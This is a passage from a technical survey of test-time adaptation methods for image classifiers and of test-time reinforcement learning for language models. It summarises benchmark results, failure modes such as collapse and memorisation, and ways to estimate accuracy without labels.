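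Computing statistics over a batch or training on it also creates a security risk, because someone who controls part of the batch can influence the model's answers for the rest. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this risk as a drawback of test-time adaptation. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping different users' inputs apart, by adapting to each input separately, or by computing statistics once from a trusted batch and keeping them fixed.

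### When the stream does not wait

Benchmarks usually release the next batch only after the model has finished adapting to the last one. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* (2023) instead uses a stream that delivers batches as fast as the unadapted model can classify them. A slow method therefore adapts to only some of the batches, and its most recently adapted model classifies the rest. If the method does not keep its updates, the unadapted model classifies the rest.

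On ImageNet-C, Tent could adapt to about a third of the batches, and its error rose from 57.3% to 61.6%. SAR's error rose from 56.2% to 63.4%, while SHOT, which is faster, went from 59.9% to 59.1% and overtook it. A method that cleaned up each image with a generative model was too slow to process more than a tiny share of the stream, so its error rose from 64.4% to 82.0%, the same as with no adaptation.

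This protocol assumes that the hospital has the spare compute to run a second model while the first adapts. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tests the case where one model must both adapt and predict, and batches that arrive while it is busy may get no predictions. The table shows results on ImageNet-C with a new batch every 39.9 milliseconds. CMF, a 2024 method, was the most accurate on average when the stream waited for the model.

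| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy if the stream waits | Batches answered | Correct answers, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% |
| New batch statistics | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 97.2% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 41.2% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 25.1% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 20.6% | 7.8% |

The last column is the share of batches answered multiplied by the accuracy on them. CMF answers only 25.1% of the batches, so even with perfect accuracy it would score lower than new statistics. When batches arrive four times more slowly, the ranking of methods is almost the same as when the stream waits for each method to finish.

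Sreeram and colleagues also limited the total time spent on adaptation. With a budget of one second, the methods that train by gradient descent usually had to stop within the first 20 or so batches, and the network then ran without further updates. For all but one of these methods, accuracy dropped to 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes, because their new running statistics were still poor estimates. The exception, a version of SHOT, had kept the source statistics and stayed at 32.2%. A developer who adapts a model briefly and then freezes it should therefore check which statistics the frozen network will use.

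Time limits matter less for a pathology laboratory that can process slides overnight than for a car or a surveillance camera. Sreeram and colleagues' rankings also depend on the hardware, because computers without a graphics card run the training steps less efficiently.

### Comparisons across many methods

Early comparisons gave different winners depending on what they varied. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) ranked EATA first on average for both single distortions and a changing sequence. Most methods did worse on the sequence than on single distortions, but CoTTA did better on the two CIFAR datasets, where it started slowly and later overtook the others. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) examined more than covariate shift. Sreeram and colleagues cite it for criticising the methods' sensitivity to their settings and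 the way researchers choose pretrained models.

In a more recent comparison, *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 methods on medical image segmentation, where the model outlines an organ or lesion. For each kind of image, they trained the same type of network on one dataset and tested it on data from elsewhere. The table gives Dice scores, which measure overlap with the experts' outlines and have a maximum of 1.

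| Images | Familiar data | New data, no adaptation | New data, Tent | Methods that raised the score, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 19 |
| Liver CT | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 20 |
| Skin lesions | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 9 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 16 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 18 |
| Bowel tissue slides | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 6 |

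Nearly every method helped on ultrasound and CT, where the source model had lost the most accuracy. Results varied widely where it had lost little, and most methods made the outlines worse on tissue slides. The effect also differed within one image. On MRI scans of brain tumours, all 20 methods improved the outline of the part that takes up contrast dye, but only six improved the outline of the whole tumour.

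SFDA-FSM, the best method on five of the six kinds of image in the table, changes the broad appearance of each new image to resemble the training images before the network processes it. On ultrasound, it raised the score from 0.48 to 0.83, well above the source model's 0.72 on familiar data. Reversing a shift would not normally raise the score above that level, so the new images may be easier to outline, or the method may do more than reverse the shift.

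### Adapting a stronger source model

A developer may be able to replace a weak model instead of adapting it. On the medium streams, Press and colleagues' adapted ResNet-50 reached 38.9% accuracy, while the strongest of their nine source models reached 47.8% without adaptation. Doing both worked better still, as adapting that strongest model with RDumb raised its accuracy to 58.4%.

The gains were smaller for vision transformers. RDumb raised the accuracy of one widely used transformer, ViT-B/16, from 42.0% to 50.2% on the medium streams, but only from 22.0% to 23.8% on the hard ones. A second transformer stayed at 22.0% on the hard streams, and a third fell from 9.3% to 8.0%. EATA lowered the accuracy of all three models on the hard streams, with ViT-B/16 falling from 22.0% to 8.6%.

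Time limits favour simple corrections for transformers as well. In Sreeram and colleagues' tests of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, NEO, which only recentres the embeddings, was the best method in 81 of 225 time-limited comparisons, but it never came first when the stream waited for each method to finish.

Vision-language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, so a developer can adapt them by adjusting the numerical form of the descriptions and leaving the image network unchanged. One approach adjusts the descriptions until the predictions for several crops of the same image agree, then resets them before the next image. Because of the reset, the order of the stream cannot affect the results, but every image needs extra computation. Methods that carry updates from one batch to the next can still be harmed by correlated and unknown classes.

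## How can language models learn from unanswered test questions?

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities. If 40 of 64 attempts at a mathematics problem give the same answer, that answer is often right, so developers were already using majority votes to improve answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the vote as a training signal. Niu and colleagues call this "scaling for learning", because extra computation at test time produces the labels the model learns from.

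### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) takes a set of questions without their answers and repeats four steps:

1. Sample 64 solutions to each question and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the question's pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the solutions, and give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
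4. Update the weights to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The table shows accuracy before and after training on four benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, AMC has 83 competition problems, MATH-500 has 500 problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
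|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

These are scores on the same questions the model trained on, not on held-out ones. That is a fair test for someone who has a fixed set of questions to answer, but it doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics in general. Zuo and colleagues also tested each trained model on the other benchmarks and found large gains there. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give figures for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

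| Questions used for training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Accuracy on AMC | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 42.9% | 65.5% |
| AMC | 11.5% | 48.9% | 66.6% |
| MATH-500 | 10.8% | 43.2% | 73.0% |

Training on the 30 AIME questions raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 32.8 points, compared with 40.3 points from training on MATH-500 itself. The model more likely learned to present its answers properly than learned that much mathematics from 30 problems. Before training, it solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions but 36.3% of the medium ones, and its solutions to the easiest averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. When Zuo and colleagues trained it on the easiest questions, its accuracy on them rose to 71.2% and the average length fell to 624 tokens.

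### Mostly correct rewards, wrong direction

The method can work even when many pseudo-labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong answer correctly receives a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It happened often because the model's wrong answers varied widely, and the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the total.

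But training can move the model away from the right answer even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose ten of 64 solutions agree on a wrong answer, two are correct and the other 52 give scattered wrong answers. The 52 rightly receive 0, so 81% of the rewards are correct. Yet training makes only the ten matching solutions more likely, and it makes the two correct ones less likely.

### When more votes make the label worse

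*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The first is that the population majority, the answer the model would give most often over unlimited attempts at the question, may be wrong. The second is sampling noise, the chance that the majority answer in a finite sample differs from the population majority.

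Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $\rho$. For an odd number $m$ of independent samples, the probability $V$ that the sample's majority differs from the population majority satisfies

$$V\;\le\;\exp\!\big(-2m\,(\rho-\tfrac12)^2\big).$$

If the model is right 80% of the time, a vote over 31 samples is wrong at most $e^{-2\times31\times0.3^2}=e^{-5.58}\approx0.4\%$ of the time, compared with 20% for a single sample. (The exact figure is about 0.009%.) If the model is right only 20% of the time, the same calculation shows that the vote is wrong at least 99.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a single sample. Increasing the number of samples to 61 raises the vote's error to at least 99.998%.

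More samples help when the model is right only slightly more than half the time. If it is right 55% of the time, a majority vote over 31 samples is wrong about 29% of the time, and one over 301 samples is wrong about 4% of the time. More samples also help when a question has many possible answers, provided the right one is the most common. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so the right answer can win with 20% of the votes if the other votes are spread over many wrong answers.

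Sampling noise shows up as a weak majority, but the vote can't distinguish a strong majority for a wrong answer from one for the right answer. Wang and colleagues therefore address only the noise, by making smaller updates on questions where the vote is close. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly accepts a majority label only when agreement is strong, and it uses negative labels to rule out some answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reducing dozens of solutions to one winning answer discards useful information about the rest.

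Wang and colleagues tested TTRL on 30 combinations of model and benchmark. They reported accuracy at the end of training instead of at its peak, which a developer could not identify without labels. TTRL raised accuracy in 23 cases, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, TTRL lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%, while their more cautious method raised it to 45.3%. That method matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of the 30 cases, but it collapsed in two of the three cases where TTRL did.

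One of these was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. As training went on, the model's answers to each question became almost unanimous, but nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong and its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop was small, but the case shows that a model's answers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

### How correct answers disappear

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why agreement keeps growing. Training usually combines the reward with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the current model. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, fully optimising this objective changes it to

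$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

which multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each update. But if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100% whether or not it is correct. He and colleagues call this sharpening.

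*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual questions through training to see how often this method goes wrong. Three models, tested on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, could already solve 44.5% of the questions before training. They learned to solve only 0.7% that they had previously failed, and got worse at 21.6%.

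The damage was concentrated in weaker models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8% of the MATH-500 questions, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because it became more reliable on questions it could already solve. The comparison between learned and damaged questions is somewhat lopsided, because Lin and colleagues describe learning as going from zero to one. A question the model used to solve 40% of the time and now always solves would apparently not count as learned.

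When the Llama model trained on MATH-500, it got worse at some questions and never solved others. Early in training, the correct answer won the vote on these questions about 58% of the time, but by the last third of training it almost never did. Once a wrong answer dominated the vote, the model rarely recovered.

One method tries to prevent damage by adjusting rewards while a question's majority answer is still changing from step to step. It reduces the reward for that answer and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. If the majority answer to a contested question later stabilizes, the method skips some of that question's updates. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this reduced the share of damaged questions from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 24.1% with TTRL to 29.2%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 42.3%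 to 45.5%.

### Checking votes with a program

These remedies still use only the model's own answers, so they cannot help when the answer the model is most likely to give is wrong from the start. Liao and colleagues add outside evidence by having a second language model turn each solution into a short Python program, which is then run. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution gets five votes instead of one.

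Suppose 30 solutions agree on a wrong answer and eight on the right one, and each solution that passes the check counts as five votes instead of one. If all eight correct solutions pass and only one of the 30 wrong ones does, the right answer gets 8 × 5 = 40 votes and the wrong one gets 29 + 5 = 34.

The checks improved on TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The AIME gain is only one and a half questions, although Liao and colleagues averaged 16 evaluations. With 16 solutions per question instead of 64, the method still reached 20.0% on AIME and used about 60% fewer tokens than TTRL, even counting the checker's.

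The checker was right only about 73% of the time for this model, so solutions that fail the check stay in the vote. Discarding them all worked less well. A program based on the solution's own reasoning can catch an arithmetic slip but may repeat a mistake in how the solution set up the problem.

More reliable checks on a model's answers can help much more. In one kind of logic puzzle, the task is to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. TTRL lowered a small model's accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%. When a logic solver checked the proposed solutions during training, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

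### Learning, sharpening or memory

Researchers disagree about what explains the gains from TTRL. The model may have learned to solve new problems, become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured, or seen the test questions during its original training.

Zuo and colleagues argue that it learns. If training only made each initial majority answer certain, the final accuracy could not exceed that of the initial vote. On AMC, they report that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B beat its initial vote by more than 20 points. Liao and colleagues' figures for the same model contradict this:

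| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, vote over 16 answers | 19.2% | 49.4% | 65.0% |
| After TTRL, single answer | 15.8% | 48.9% | 73.0% |

Here TTRL beats the vote only on MATH-500. The two teams may have used different prompts or settings, which can strongly affect this model's results. Training is still useful where it only matches the vote, because voting used about 37 times as many tokens per question.

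The evidence for sharpening is better. He et al. trained a small model on 25 questions, one at a time, using its confidence as the reward. Training changed whether its preferred answer was correct on only three questions, correcting two answers and making one wrong. In longer runs on a large set of questions, majority-vote training at first matched training with the true answers, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

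But sharpening the answers to each question separately cannot explain all the results. He and colleagues also trained the model on six questions, one at a time, where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong. The model still learned to answer two other questions that it had previously got wrong. Wang and colleagues found that two models learned to solve some MATH-500 questions that their initial votes had got wrong, but the models also lost some of the answers that the votes had got right.

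Training can fail even when the test set is small, as it did in the collapses on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. He et al. conclude that training on a small test set is relatively safe because it changes the model less.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that models had memorized test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% correctly from the incomplete text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a benchmark released in 2025, the Qwen model reproduced none of the missing text and answered 2% correctly.

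Wu and colleagues also found that random rewards, and even rewards for wrong majority answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but had little effect on Llama or harmed it. Much of the Qwen model's gain only restored the accuracy it had without the official chat template, the standard formatting around a question. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not help reliably, and reversed rewards quickly harmed it.

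These results make Qwen's scores on older benchmarks poor evidence of learning. They do not show that majority-vote training needs contaminated questions, because majority labels, unlike random ones, are often right. Llama-3.1-8B gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 although it had memorized few of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B could not complete any AIME 2025 question when given 60% of it. Yet TTRL raised the accuracy of the model's instruction-tuned version on that benchmark from 6.1% to 17.4% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

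Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the model more reliably giving answers it could already reach, partly because it presents them correctly. It appears to solve few questions that it couldn't solve before, and memorization probably inflates some of the Qwen results.

### Learning from the wording of the questions

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, avoid guessing the answers during training. Their method trains the model to predict the words of the test questions themselves. It minimises perplexity, which for a question of $T$ tokens is

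$$\mathcal P(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

The method skips questions with a perplexity below about 20, since the model already predicts them well, and gives the least predictable ones the most weight. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. To limit forgetting, the method trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

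Learning to predict a question helps a model answer it only if the gradients of the two tasks align, as with the self-supervised tasks used for images. Hu and colleagues checked this using known answers and found that the inner product of the gradients was non-negative in 98.75% of 400 batches. Each batch contained 50 questions, so the gradients may still have conflicted for many individual questions.

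The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three rows give ROUGE scores, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, with a maximum of 1. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems with exact answers.

| | No adaptation | Tent | Lower perplexity on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.321 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.237 |
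| Finance | 0.233 | 0.037 | 0.324 |
| GSM8K | 76.1% | 75.8% | 80.7% |

Tent, which trains the model to be more confident, made the longer answers much worse. Lowering perplexity raised their ROUGE scores, but the model may have adopted the style of the field without learning more about it. On GSM8K, a stricter test, the gains ranged from about half a point for two of the four models to 13.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

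In most of the results, the model trained on the whole set of questions before answering them. When the questions instead arrived in sequence and the model updated after every 100, the medicine score rose only to 0.134.

### Answering the questions together

Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, look for a set of answers that fit together. A language model can treat earlier questions and answers as worked examples, so they score a set of proposed answers by

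$$p(y_1,\dots,y_N\mid x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}p\big(y_n\mid x_n,(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{n-1},y_{n-1})\big).$$

Suppose the task is to label three film reviews as positive or negative. The model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.6 for the first review, 0.8 for the second after seeing one correct example, and 0.9 for the third after seeing two. The correct set of labels then scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43. If wrong examples make the later answers harder to predict, a set of wrong labels scores lower.

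Trying every possible set of answers would take far too long, so one version of the method improves the answers over several rounds. The model first answers each question separately. In each later round, it answers every question again, using a random selection of the other questions and their latest answers as examples. The weights never change, so this version also works on models available only through a company's interface.

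With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 52.2% to 91.4%, slightly above the 89.9% reached with correct worked examples. Since the model reached 91.4%, it probably already knew most of the mathematics, and the examples probably helped mainly by showing it how to lay out a solution. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 42.5% to 52.8%.

Another version trains the model to produce answers with a high joint score. It raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on 13 language tasks from 60.1% to 83.1%. Answering in rounds reached 79.3%, and training on correct labels reached 90.1%. This version works only when the possible answers form a fixed list.

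Training on the joint score can also cause collapse. In the film example, if every review is labelled positive, the labels might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98, because the model learns from its examples that the answer is always "positive". These labels score 0.44, more than the correct ones. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore add a reward for varied answers, similar to the diversity term in SHOT. This reward carries the same risk as SHOT's term when one answer really is much more common than the others.

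Both versions depend on the model's ability to learn from examples. A model that gains little from correct worked examples will also gain little from its own. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, correct examples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only from 37.3% to 38.7%, and the model's own examples lowered it to 36.4%.

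## Can one tell without labels whether adaptation is helping?

Settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps often determine whether an adaptation method helps or collapses. Many researchers choose these settings using the test set's labels, or don't explain how they chose them. A user without labels, such as a hospital, has to choose them some other way and so may not get the published gains.

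In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024), Cygert, Sójka and colleagues tested seven methods on five image datasets. For each method that needs tuning, they tried at least eight combinations of settings, then used several criteria in turn to pick one. The table shows the resulting accuracy in four cases. AdaContrast trains all of a network's weights, partly by making altered copies of an image produce similar features. MEMO adapts to one image at a time and restores the source model after each.

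| Criterion for choosing the settings | Tent, CIFAR-100-C | EATA, ImageNet-C | AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | MEMO, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No adaptation) | 53.6% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Lowest entropy | 5.3% | 2.0% | 33.3% | 22.6% |
| Most consistent predictions for altered copies | 59.6% | 23.4% | 3.9% | 24.4% |
| Densest groups of similar images | 40.8% | 19.3% | 31.8% | 23.4% |
| Best accuracy on another benchmark | 59.6% | 14.6% | 31.8% | 23.9% |
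| Best accuracy on labelled source data | 59.9% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Best accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 59.2% | 32.3% | 31.8% | 23.6% |
| Best accuracy on all test labels | 60.2% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

Choosing the settings with the lowest entropy worked very badly for Tent and EATA, because it favours settings that cause collapse. Consistency was a better criterion for the entropy methods, while density was better for methods that train on altered copies.

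The ranking of methods also depended on the criterion. EATA ranked second and Tent sixth when the researchers used all the test labels, but Tent beat EATA under four of the five criteria that need no test labels. MEMO rose from fourth to first or second. Its settings matter less because it starts afresh with every image, but this also makes it about ten times slower than the other methods.

Settings that work well on a short stream can fail on a longer one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C images ten times, Tent reached 60.4% accuracy with the best settings but only 28.7% with settings chosen on another benchmark. The only criteria for choosing settings that worked reasonably well in every scenario used labels, either from the source data or for a few test images.

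Choosing settings with 100 test labels usually gave accuracy within a percentage point of the best possible, though EATA fell 3.7 points short on ImageNet-C. A sample this small cannot distinguish similar settings. If two settings give different answers on 10% of images, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. But 100 labels are easily enough to rule out a collapsed model, which prevents the largest losses.

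Even a well-tuned adaptation method can still be less accurate than the unadapted model. On DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, the source model was 54.7% accurate. Six of the seven methods did worse, even when the researchers tuned them with all the test labels.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

To decide whether to adapt, a developer needs to know how accurate the source and adapted models are. A model's average confidence is a good estimate of its accuracy if the model is well calibrated, but entropy minimisation distorts that confidence. When Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on a changing sequence of distortions in CIFAR-100-C in *AETTA*, average confidence differed from the adapted model's true accuracy by 58 percentage points.

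Their own method uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. It classifies each batch once with the whole adapted network and ten times with dropout, then counts how often the answers differ. Suppose a share $q_k$ of all such networks would choose class $k$ for an input. Two independently drawn networks then disagree with probability

$$1-\sum_k q_k^2.$$

If a fraction $q_k$ of the networks predict class $k$, and the true class is $k$ with the same probability $q_k$, then the probability that two randomly drawn networks disagree equals the probability that one randomly drawn network is wrong. For example, if 80% of the networks answer "tumour" for a certain kind of patch and 80% of those patches contain tumour, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 32%.

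The estimate therefore requires that the dropout networks behave like independent models and that their votes match the true label frequencies. Either condition can fail at a new hospital. If a scanner produces darker images that make every dropout network misclassify healthy tissue as tumour, the networks will agree and the estimated error will be close to zero.

Collapse causes the same problem, so Lee and colleagues add a correction. If $E$ is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and $E_{\max}$ its highest possible value, they estimate the error as

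$$\left(\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-3}\times\text{disagreement}.$$

This correction raises the estimated error when the model predicts one class much more often than the others, even if that class really is more common. For example, if a tenth of a hospital's patches contain tumour and the model predicts that proportion correctly, the correction multiplies the disagreement by 9.7, so 4% disagreement gives an estimated error of 39%.

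On the standard benchmarks, where classes are balanced, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than average confidence was. Across six adaptation methods, they were off by 5 to 10 points on average, depending on the dataset and type of stream. The largest average error for any one method was 20 points.

Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to reset the model to its source version whenever the last five estimates were lower than the five before, or when an estimate fell below a fixed threshold. On a stream of changing distortions, this raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points. Nearly all of that came from Tent and EATA, which gained 37 and 49 points because they had been failing. Three more stable methods lost 5 to 6 points each because the resets erased useful adaptation.

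In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues look at how answers change over time. The source model classifies 1,000 images, RDumb adapts it for 1,000 steps, and the adapted model classifies the same images again. Each changed answer adds the image's initial confidence percentile, a number from 0 to 1, to a total $x$. Entropy minimisation tightens clusters, so it should change few answers if the images already form tight clusters, which is also when the source model tends to be accurate. A curve fitted to labelled images converts the total into an accuracy, in per cent:

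$$75.66-0.32\,x+0.00036\,x^2.$$

If 200 answers change and their average percentile is 0.5, then $x$ is 100 and the estimated accuracy is 47%.

Over 23 datasets, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 5.75 points on average, compared with 8.17 for the next best method and 26 for average confidence. The method assumes that the fitted curve also holds for the new data. It was off by 21.6 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of hard natural photographs, and by 18.1 on images from unknown classes. It also estimates the accuracy of the source model rather than the adapted one, so a low estimate suggests room for improvement but doesn't show whether adaptation has helped.

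### Agreement between models

A developer with several different models can use a regularity that researchers have found across many datasets. Models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on new data too. The relation is close to a straight line if one first converts each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function. The rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so the developer can use it to find the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ and then estimate each model's accuracy on the new data from

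$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})+b.$$

With a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of 0, a model that is 95% accurate on the old data should be about 89% accurate on the new.

The pattern fails for some shifts. Models with 92–95% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images had anywhere from 10% to 50% accuracy on images with random noise. However, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that adapting the models restored the pattern almost perfectly.

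A simple model suggests why. Suppose the features of two equally common classes are normally distributed with means $\pm\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta})$. If a shift only multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the standard deviations by $\gamma$, the number inside $\Phi$ is multiplied by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier, so plotting its value after the shift against its value before puts all classifiers on one line. Before adaptation, noise also changed the direction of the class means, and their cosine similarity to the originals averaged 0.69. Recomputing the batch statistics raised this to 0.99, leaving mostly a change of scale.

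On Camelyon17, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 13.5 points for unadapted models and 2.3 points for models adapted with Tent. The method is therefore good at estimating an adapted model's accuracy, but less good at showing whether adaptation helped, because that also requires estimating the unadapted model's accuracy. Tent raised accuracy by about 20 points in this experiment, which such estimates would probably show, but they could easily miss a gain of 5 points.

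Kim and colleagues also used the pattern for tuning. If all the adapted models lie on one rising line, the model with the highest accuracy on labelled source data is also the best on the new data. On Camelyon17, the model chosen this way was within 0.6 points of the best available on average, while the one with the lowest entropy was 32 points below the best. The method worked less well for choosing learning rates on ImageNet-C, where its choice was 9.7 points below the best because models adapted with very small learning rates did not fall on the line.

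The approach needs source data, though 5% of it worked nearly as well as the full set. It works best for methods that update batch statistics or features. The pattern was much weaker for a method that adjusts only the final classifier.

Every estimator needs assumptions of this kind. Jhawar and Wang constructed two worlds with identical inputs. The kept model's error is 56% in one and 21% in the other, so any estimate made from the inputs alone must be off by at least 17 points in one of them.

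### Choosing a method before adapting

Jhawar and Wang also tested how well a developer could choose a method before running any. The options were to keep the source model, recompute the batch statistics, or run Tent, DeYO or ROID (a 2024 method). They measured each choice by its regret, its error rate minus that of the best option.

Each pair of test streams contained exactly the same images, in random order in one stream and grouped by class in the other. The best option differed between the two streams in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126. In a smaller set of tests, the best option also changed half the time when batches shrank from 200 images to 20.

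A summary that ignores order is the same for both streams in a pair, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Jhawar and Wang trained a selector on streams with known labels and tested it on distortions, or pairs of image styles, left out of training. The selector's only inputs were statistics of the source model's outputs. Regret is in percentage points.

| Basis for the choice | Regret, CIFAR-100-C | Best option chosen | Regret, DomainNet-126 | Best option chosen |
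|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the source model | 4.980 | 50.2% | 1.933 | 45.6% |
| Statistics that ignore order | 1.247 | 65.0% | 1.933 | 45.6% |
| Statistics that reflect order | 0.312 | 76.6% | 0.034 | 93.3% |

On DomainNet-126, eleven numbers were enough for the result in the last row. They describe how the source model's confidence, entropy, predicted classes and raw outputs vary and drift from one group of 32 images to the next. Even a linear model using these numbers had a regret of only 0.061.

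This was an easy test, however. Keeping the source model was best for all 36 grouped DomainNet streams, while ROID was best for most of the others. A selector could therefore do well just by detecting whether images of the same class arrived together.

The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-100-C streams generated at random instead of in matched pairs. On these streams, the selector using statistics that reflect order had a regret of 0.338, compared with 0.210 for the best version of an earlier selector that ignores order. Information about order is useful only if the order varies between streams in a way that affects the choice. To train such a selector, a hospital would also need labelled practice streams that resemble its own.

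### Alarms for a running system

A model may start well and deteriorate later, so a developer also needs to monitor it while it runs. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) track a lower bound on the model's average error since deployment. They raise an alarm when this bound exceeds the source model's error on familiar data by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 points.

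Without labels, they have to infer errors from uncertainty. The monitor flags every input whose highest class probability is below a threshold. For any classifier,

$$\text{error}=\text{share flagged}-\text{share flagged but right}+\text{share unflagged but wrong}.$$

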